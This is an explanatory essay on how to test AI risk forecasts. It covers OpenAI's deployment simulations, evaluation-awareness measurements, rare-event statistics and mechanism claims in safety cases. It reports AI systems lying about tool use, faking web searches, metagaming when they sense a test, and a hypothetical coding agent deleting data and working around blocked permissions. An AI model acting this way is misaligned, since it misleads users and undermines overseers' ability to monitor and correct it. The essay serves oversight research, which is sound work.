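The researchers compared the forecasts with the previous model's rate and with predictions based on Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI already used before releases. These tests were built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and they cover only nine of the categories. To convert test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and some of the resulting forecasts were poor.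 For non-violent crime, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

### How the forecasts did

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column compares the simulation's log loss with the log loss from repeating GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast, in nats per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 rate | Log loss against the old rate |
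|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 97.4 better |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 10.3 better |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 6.0 better |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.9 better |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.4 worse |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 7.6 worse |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 57.0 worse |
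| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 99.6 worse |

Some of these forecasts are impressive. The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast implied a large fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

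A regulator who allowed a factor of two either way would have passed 15 of the 20 forecasts. The other five were all too low, which is the dangerous direction. If the forecasts had simply repeated GPT-5.2's rates, 13 would have passed.

The result that OpenAI has publicised most is the simulation's success in predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. Across three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model ever failed its test for extremism. When the researchers ran the simulations, they already had the outcomes for all but the four changes in GPT-5.4. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

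Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This figure makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. Using GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 would also have given a median of about 1.5.

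The simulation did not beat the previous rate in the registered test. It had the lower log loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Williams and colleagues checked this with a sign-flip test. If neither method is better, the difference in each category could as easily have gone the other way, so the test compares the real result with the results from every combination of signs. About 66% of the combinations were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result (p = 0.66).

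A few common behaviours determined that outcome. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was worse by 65 nats per 100,000 replies, but without the fabricated-facts category it would have been better by 35. The registered baseline for fabricated facts was also miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the average favoured the simulation, though not significantly, and correcting the figure reversed the sign. The actual rate of extremist content was 3.5 times the forecast, but this hardly affected the total because such content is rare. A regulator who worries more about extremism than about a misused browser would have to weight the categories by severity before seeing the results.

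The simulation had a lower loss than the Challenging Prompts baseline in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

They have a reasonable defence of the failed test. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the old rate is hard to beat where nothing changes. The simulation had a lower multiplicative error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a regulator can't know beforehand which rates will change, only where the simulation forecasts a big change. Based on the rounded rates in the paper, it forecast one in eight categories for GPT-5.4, and its log loss was lower than the old rate's in four of them and higher in the other four. That is only one release, but so far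 it gives a regulator little reason to trust the simulation over the old rate when the two disagree.

The method can also find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that release, although the researchers ran the search afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that nothing new would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, and a search of 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. That threshold assumes that the search notices anything that occurs at least ten times, and a sample of this size would miss much rarer failures.

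### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because users ask for different things after the release, or because the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the artificial setting. Comparing this simulation with the one that ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the change in what users ask for.

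The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If a setting halves the rate and a change in users makes the simulated rate twice what it should be, the forecast will be perfect. An instrumentalist would give it full marks despite both large errors, but the next forecast could be badly wrong if only one of them persisted.

Most of the largest errors came from the setting. Without it, the researchers estimate, the worst error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate replies and the software ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed. This is a mechanism claim about the forecasting tool, and it can be tested on later releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with GPT-5.6 in July, gives a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in a simulation of the previous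 model on its own conversations. It also reports no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. After the miss on GPT-5.4, that result needs checking against real conversations.

Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this drift may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The researchers now think they should have used only the latest conversations, which might help.

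### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness can make a forecast from a test too low. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another monitor searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model's overseers will judge it.

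| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
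| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question test) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The contrast in the first column is the study's clearest result. The model usually relied on crude clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In some of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out ChatGPT or asking for help with school assignments.

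The 26.80% figure for scheming tests pools 15 sets of tests, but nearly all of it comes from one large set about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 44%. In eight of the 15 sets, the model never mentioned a test.

Awareness matters only if it changes behaviour, and it seems to here. A monitor rated how much metagaming affected the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 51 in tests for scheming, 73 in tests for cheating, and below 0.1 in both real and simulated use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also reports that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

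Oddly, the model showed slightly less awareness in simulation than in real use. A reply in the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less in simulations without simulated tools. If so, the figure is low partly because the simulation leaves out some of the errors and unexpected changes that occur in real use.

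At least for chat, these results weaken the objection that an AI model could make a false risk model look accurate by behaving well when it thinks it is being tested. But they cover one AI model, and they rely on monitors that can detect its awareness of being tested only if it writes that awareness down or can report it when asked.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is simple because the old conversation contains nearly everything needed to test the new model. Replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files, servers and other people's work. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk the incidents the developer wants to forecast, and rebuilding every system as it stood during the original session is rarely possible.

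OpenAI's researchers used another language model to simulate the results of an agent's tool calls, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex. When the new agent runs a command, the simulating model generates a plausible result. It can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that day, a database of past tool results and read-only connections to some services. A judge then compares the simulated continuation with the real one and guesses which is real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. In July, with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the figure was 42%.

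The incidents here, such as deleting cloud data without permission or getting around security controls, resemble those of the fictitious coding agent. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would do these things more often than GPT-5.5, and reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. OpenAI does not treat the simulation as a direct measure of the risk to outside customers, because they use the agent differently. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks.

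The simulation regenerates only one turn at a time. In early experiments with chat, simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts. Long tasks may be different, because a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to an incident. In an account of incidents with long-running models, OpenAI itself advised that tests match real use in length as well as content.

### Changes to the measurement

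The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, at about the time GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The researchers say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the forecasts were blind. But the model had been public for weeks by then, so no regulator could have used the April forecasts to decide on its release.

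The forecasts that did well in June were not the ones that readers could see in March, and the difference may be large. The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published with the model in March, implied that eight of the eleven kinds of disallowed content would become rarer than under GPT-5.2. By the rates in the June paper, eight of the eleven became more common, and the March forecasts had the direction right for only four. The comparison is rough because the two documents give different rates for GPT-5.2. For sexual content, one gives 59.5 per 100,000 replies and the other gives 88.7. OpenAI also used the March figures mainly to look for large increases.

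With the next release, OpenAI skipped the second step of the procedure. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000. In July, the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, but OpenAI found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledged that it had changed the simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and said it would prioritize such checks in future. Improving a bad simulation is reasonable, but under the instrumentalist standard the GPT-5.5 forecasts provide no support for the risk model. A developer could avoid this problem by running the old simulation alongside the new one for one release.

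The July forecasts compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors common to both largely cancel. OpenAI called a change significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for the number of categories. At that threshold, 20 unchanged categories would still produce about two significant changes.

The grader is a further weakness because it is one of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had validated it for earlier safety reports, but a forecast that matches the later count shows only that the grader flagged the expected number of replies. If the grader misses a kind of deception before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will still score highly. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, on the assumption that this reveals what the model is doing. That assumption may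 be becoming less reliable, since OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also chose the categories, holds the conversations and reports the scores. Press coverage did little to correct for this. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the results on direction (92% against 54%) but left out the failed test against the previous rate and the 21-fold miss.

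### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors could run their own simulations if they had realistic conversations to start from. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations. Researchers gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for consent to publish. Williams and colleagues had three of OpenAI's models write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with the models' real rates. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time.

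*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but far too imprecise for a licence that depends on whether a rate is 3 or 5. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predate the behaviour.

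Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for one category, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating alignment tests, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. But neither ranking has been compared with the other companies' real incident rates, which those companies hold. Williams and colleagues have asked other laboratories to check public data against their own traffic.

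The public data was least accurate for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked most closely to agents, such as lying about tools or finished work. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. An auditor of the fictitious coding agent would need public records of long sessions with tools, checked against a developer's private records.

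## What a record without accidents can show about rare harm

OpenAI could check its forecasts because the misbehaviour was common enough to count. Safety cases also have to cover catastrophes that should never happen. For these, the developer usually has only a record in which nothing has gone badly wrong yet. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on the record's length, and showing that a catastrophe is very unlikely takes an extremely long record.

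### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, for example by helping someone make a nerve agent. Before release, the developer checks a sample of 1 million conversations. The chance that the sample contains at least one catastrophic failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^−0.1 ≈ 9.5%.

More than nine times out of ten, the developer will find nothing, just as it would if the chatbot were perfectly safe.

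A clean record does rule out high failure rates, because they would probably have produced a failure by now. Let p be the failure rate and n the number of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still gives a clean record a 5% chance comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is nearly −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. A million clean conversations give a bound of 3 in a million, 30 times the chatbot's true rate. To bound the rate at one in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million clean conversations, or 46 million for 99% confidence. If one failure turns up, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47 million conversations.

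The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A developer who used it on many systems would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular chatbot is within the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

A busy service might collect 30 million conversations within days of release. But if the true rate is one in 10 million, those conversations will contain three catastrophes on average. The rule also assumes that the sample resembles later use, so 30 million conversations with the same few thousand testers would provide much weaker evidence.

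### A billion hours without failure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers took over critical controls. The requirement they quote most often for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

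In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait to see such a system fail even once. They took a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in 10 billion hours. If testers ran one copy day and night, the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure is hardly enough to estimate a rate.

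Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the wait enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If it had kept improving at that pace, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that patches each jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) as users discover it may similarly be left with many rare ones.

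Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely have to act and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing falls to 1.3 years. Chatbots are closer to this exception than flight controls, because developers can run many conversations at once.

Engineers also tried to reach tiny failure rates by multiplying larger ones. Three teams write separate versions of a program, the versions vote, and the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will coincide only about once in several billion hours. But if they coincide once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of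 one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. AI developers could make the same mistake with layers of safeguards. If a model's own refusals, an input filter and a monitor each miss one attack in 1,000, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of one in a billion, but a prompt strange enough to get past the filter may well get past the other two.

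The rule of three limits the failure rate, but a regulator may be more interested in how long the good record will last. Littlewood and Strigini started from a prior that represents complete ignorance of the failure rate and updated it on t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of a further t hours without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. After a million conversations without harm, the chance that the next 10 million will also be without harm is 1 in 11.

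An observer with good reason to trust the system can expect more, but most of the confidence then comes from that reason. In one example, an observer who wants even odds that the system will last a million hours, but is willing to test it for only a thousand, has to believe in those odds almost from the start.

A developer's history with earlier products doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nobody knows anything else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So if a company's last ten models all proved safe enough, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh would not. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, since the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

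Other authors later said that Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied this, saying that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

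By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini thought the main doubt now concerned the testing equipment and the method for deciding whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations has the same difficulty. A developer could replay 30 million of them without harming anybody. If the model fails once in 10 million conversations, the replay would produce about three real failures, but a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 3,000 false alarms. If the grader also misses half the real failures, the developer needs 60 million clean conversations instead of 30 million to support the same claim. Williams and colleagues, who developed the replay method, still consider traditional stress tests crucial for very rare risks.

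### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of these calculations because they now have a long record. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

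| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

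The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore barely show that Waymo's cars are no worse than human drivers. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a separate death rate.

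Over 271 million miles, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a death or serious injury per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is roughly 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures are much larger because they assumed a 20% improvement over human drivers, and a 95% improvement can be detected in far fewer miles.

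The comparison covers only some kinds of driving. The human figures exclude freeways, and the cities have little snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo did the calculations itself, although other researchers can repeat them using public crash reports.

For a regulator, when Waymo collected these miles may matter more than how many it collected. They came from cars already in service. Waymo calls the record "retrospective validation" and says it uses a safety case to decide, before release, whether a version of the software is safe enough. A regulator who had demanded this record before allowing the cars on the road would never have received it. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes, with rules that change as the evidence comes in.

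### Starting from what the engineers believe

Developers who can't wait for a long record need other information, such as what their engineers had good reason to believe before testing. Bayesian statistics can combine that belief with the record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts could honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the expert's confidence in one or two claims and assumes the worst about the rest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies a simple case in which one expert makes a single claim.

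Before any testing, assuming the worst is very costly. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, the remaining 1% could belong to a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%.

A clean record helps because it soon rules out systems that fail that often. Suppose the chatbot's safety team is 90% confident that the rate of catastrophic failure is at most one in 100 million, and the regulator's limit is one in 10 million. In the worst case, the other 10% belongs to rates just above the limit, which a clean record takes longest to rule out. After n million clean conversations, confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

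0.9e^(−n/100) / (0.9e^(−n/100) + 0.1e^(−n/10)).

Confidence reaches 95% after about 8 million conversations. A team that started at 50% confidence would need 33 million, slightly more than the rule of three requires.

The saving comes entirely from the team's initial 90%, which it has to justify. Its reasons will mostly be claims about mechanism, for example that the developer removed the relevant chemistry from the training data and that the model can't work it out from what remains. A researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way discussed the difficulty in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a safety engineers' mailing list. The researcher wrote that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence, but that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that earlier confidence.

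### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Testers can also concentrate on conversations that look dangerous. Suppose 1% of conversations concern toxic chemicals and every catastrophic failure occurs in one of them. An overall failure rate of one in 10 million is then a rate of one in 100,000 among those conversations, so 300,000 of them without a failure are as informative as 30 million failure-free conversations of all kinds.

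This depends on the mechanism claim that the failures happen nowhere else. If a user can get the same instructions by asking for a short story or a translation, the 300,000 conversations may not include a single such case.

Without that claim, this way of sampling weakens the bound. If half the test conversations come from the dangerous 1% of actual use and half from everything else, only the second half provides evidence about the other 99%. The developer then needs about twice as many clean conversations for the same bound as it would with a plain random sample. Concentrating on dangerous cases is still a sensible way to find failures to fix.

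### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Testers can estimate the probability that a language model will give a harmful reply to a particular prompt, even when that reply is too unlikely to appear in an ordinary test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues measured how the highest such probability in a set of prompts rises as the set grows, then extrapolated the trend. They reported successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

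For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 10,000 prompts has a chance of one in 100,000. If the trend continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a chance of one in 1,000. Users who send a million prompts a day would then probably see harmful replies fairly soon, even though the testers never saw one.

The mechanism claim is that unseen failures are more extreme versions of ones testers can already measure. A failure caused by a hidden trigger phrase would not fit this claim, because prompts without the phrase might show no increase in the probability of failure. People trying to cause harm also don't pick prompts at random.

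Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers can test a mechanical part under extra stress because its behaviour usually changes smoothly with the load, whereas ordinary software fails on particular combinations of events. Probabilities from a language model may change more smoothly. But as Butler and Finelli warned, a method that is accurate at moderate failure rates may still be wrong at very low ones, where the test that would reveal the error is impractical. Developers can at least check each forecast against what happens over the next tenfold increase in use.

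### Counting smaller accidents

A precursor event is a frequent, minor event that people think shares its cause with a rare, severe one. Soon after Kalra and Paddock published their RAND figures, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He noted that seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, prevent many crashes from killing anyone. By his reading of the figures, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show within a year that their crash rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

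To draw a conclusion about deaths, he would also need the mechanism claim that a driverless car's crash is no more likely to kill someone than a human driver's. Waymo's figures allow a rough check of a similar claim about injuries. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 involves a death or serious injury. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have involved one, but only about 3 did.

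The method erred on the safe side by overestimating severe crashes, and one likely reason is that the mix of crashes changed. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. If driverless cars had instead avoided mostly minor crashes, the same method would have underestimated the severe ones.

For the fictitious coding agent, the right precursor to count depends on which risk model is true. The team would count misread instructions under Model A and attempts to work around blocked permissions under Model B. If Model B is true, a fall in misread instructions is very weak evidence that the agent is less likely to delete another database.

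The relationship can also change once a company tries to reduce the count. If the team trains the agent against the workarounds that monitors catch, the count will fall even if the agent keeps finding workarounds that they miss. People can also notice a precursor and draw the wrong conclusion, as they did with the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

### Building a scenario from estimates

When there is no suitable minor event to count, analysts can divide a possible disaster into steps and ask experts to estimate each one. Suppose experts believe that 200 groups a year would try to use an AI system to attack a hospital's computers. They expect the safeguards to miss 5% of these attempts, the system's help to make the attack succeed in 2% of the cases the safeguards miss, and 10% of successful attacks to kill someone. The expected number of fatal attacks a year is

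200 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02,

or one in 50 years.

That figure is very uncertain. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three either way and the errors are independent, the figure could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four, it could be wrong by a factor of 81. The true rate could then be anything from more than one fatal attack a year to one in 4,000 years.

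This approach relies more on claims about mechanism than the others do, because the list of steps is itself an explanation of how the harm would happen. The estimate is too low if attackers have a route the experts left out. Littlewood and Strigini criticised software reliability models on similar grounds. Analysts often derive such a model from the program's own design, so it leaves out whatever the designers overlooked.

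*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that established risk-analysis techniques have so far been used fairly little for frontier AI, although some recent proposals adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation.

Parts of a scenario model can still meet the instrumentalist standard. A red team can measure how often the safeguards fail, and the developer can forecast that rate for the next release and compare the forecast with the result. But attacks on hospitals that succeed with the system's help will probably be so rare that nobody could check the last two estimates for many years. A regulator who approves the system because of the 0.02 figure is relying on the experts' account of how such attacks happen.

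## Judging a risk model by whether its explanation is true

A realist reviewer would separately check each claim about mechanisms in the experts' account of hospital attacks, or in any other risk model. AI developers can already supply good evidence for some of these claims, but much less for the claim that a system has no hidden tendency to cause harm. That claim matters most once the system is able to cause harm.

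### What "true" means for a risk model

Risk models are mostly about causes. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argued that an explanation must show how an outcome depends on its causes, and that this dependence must stay stable under certain changes. He later held that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention changes C without affecting E by any other route, as when an experimenter decides by coin toss who gets a drug.

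The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Anyone who knows about the pills can correctly predict this, but the pills don't explain it, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

By this definition, Model B's central claim is true if changing the number of blocked permissions changes the number of serious incidents. The safety team can test this in a sealed copy of a customer's system, where the agent can do no real damage. Suppose the team runs 200,000 sessions and adds one extra block to each session in a random half. Model B forecasts the usual 2 incidents in the unchanged half and 22 in the other, because it predicts one additional incident for every 5,000 extra blocks. Model A forecasts 2 in each half. If the agent believes the copy is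 a real system, this experiment distinguishes the models far more clearly than a million sessions with the stricter customer would.

Causal claims usually hold only over some range. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but this stops being true if it is stretched too far. Woodward calls a relationship invariant under the interventions for which it still holds. Model B's figure of 1 in 5,000 might be invariant up to ten times the usual number of blocks but fail at a hundred times, when users lose patience and switch the agent off.

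A mechanism claim is "approximately true", in a fairly definite sense, if it gets the size of an effect right within a stated margin, over a stated range of changes, and the new deployment lies inside that range. Developers can put the margin and the range in the safety case, where reviewers can challenge either.

Good forecasts alone don't supply the range. Zou (2026) uses the example of a self-driving car in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Engineers also need to know what happens to safety when visibility worsens during a journey or a sensor starts to fail, which is a question about causes.

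A claim about blocked permissions can be true and useful without describing the agent's neural network. Some philosophers hold that more detailed explanations are always better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with that view: any single chemical in tobacco smoke explains only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. On Woodward's account, one explanation is deeper than another if it lets us answer more questions about what would happen under different conditions. For example, a deeper version of Model B would also predict what happens when the team rewrites the error message.

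### Four kinds of mechanism claim

Clymer and colleagues describe inability, trustworthiness and control arguments, which depend respectively on mechanism claims about the system's capabilities, its dispositions (what it tends to do) and its safeguards. Nearly every safety case also needs a fourth kind of mechanism claim, about the people and equipment around the system.

| Claim | Example for the coding agent | Evidence that could support it | Result that would refute it |
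|---|---|---|---|
| A capability is absent | The agent cannot break out of its sealed workspace | It still fails after extra training on the necessary skills, with good tools and expert help | One confirmed escape, using resources that a real user could have |
| A disposition is absent | The agent does not try to get around blocked permissions | It stops at blocks that experimenters place at random in work it takes to be real | Workarounds that keep appearing in some realistic kind of task |
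| A safeguard works for the stated reason | A filter prevents leaks because it recognises passwords | It catches passwords in unfamiliar formats, and leaks increase when the team turns it off | It misses passwords after a trivial change of format, or leaks stay the same without it |
| People and surroundings respond as assumed | Staff shut the agent down within a day of an alarm | Unannounced drills and records of earlier alarms | An alarm that nobody answers over a holiday weekend |

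Claims that a system lacks a capability are easy to refute but hard to establish, because someone may always try harder to elicit the capability than the testers did. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers who hope to find a system safe may test it on unusually difficult tasks. If the system fails those tasks, the developers learn little about whether it could do easier ones that are just as dangerous.

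Some capabilities cannot be tested at all. The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues has to cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. They propose watching for such attacks after release and taking the system offline in time. This replaces a claim about the system's abilities with claims about a safeguard and the staff who operate it. Barrett and colleagues reply that it is hard to be confident of detecting something when nobody knows what it will look like.

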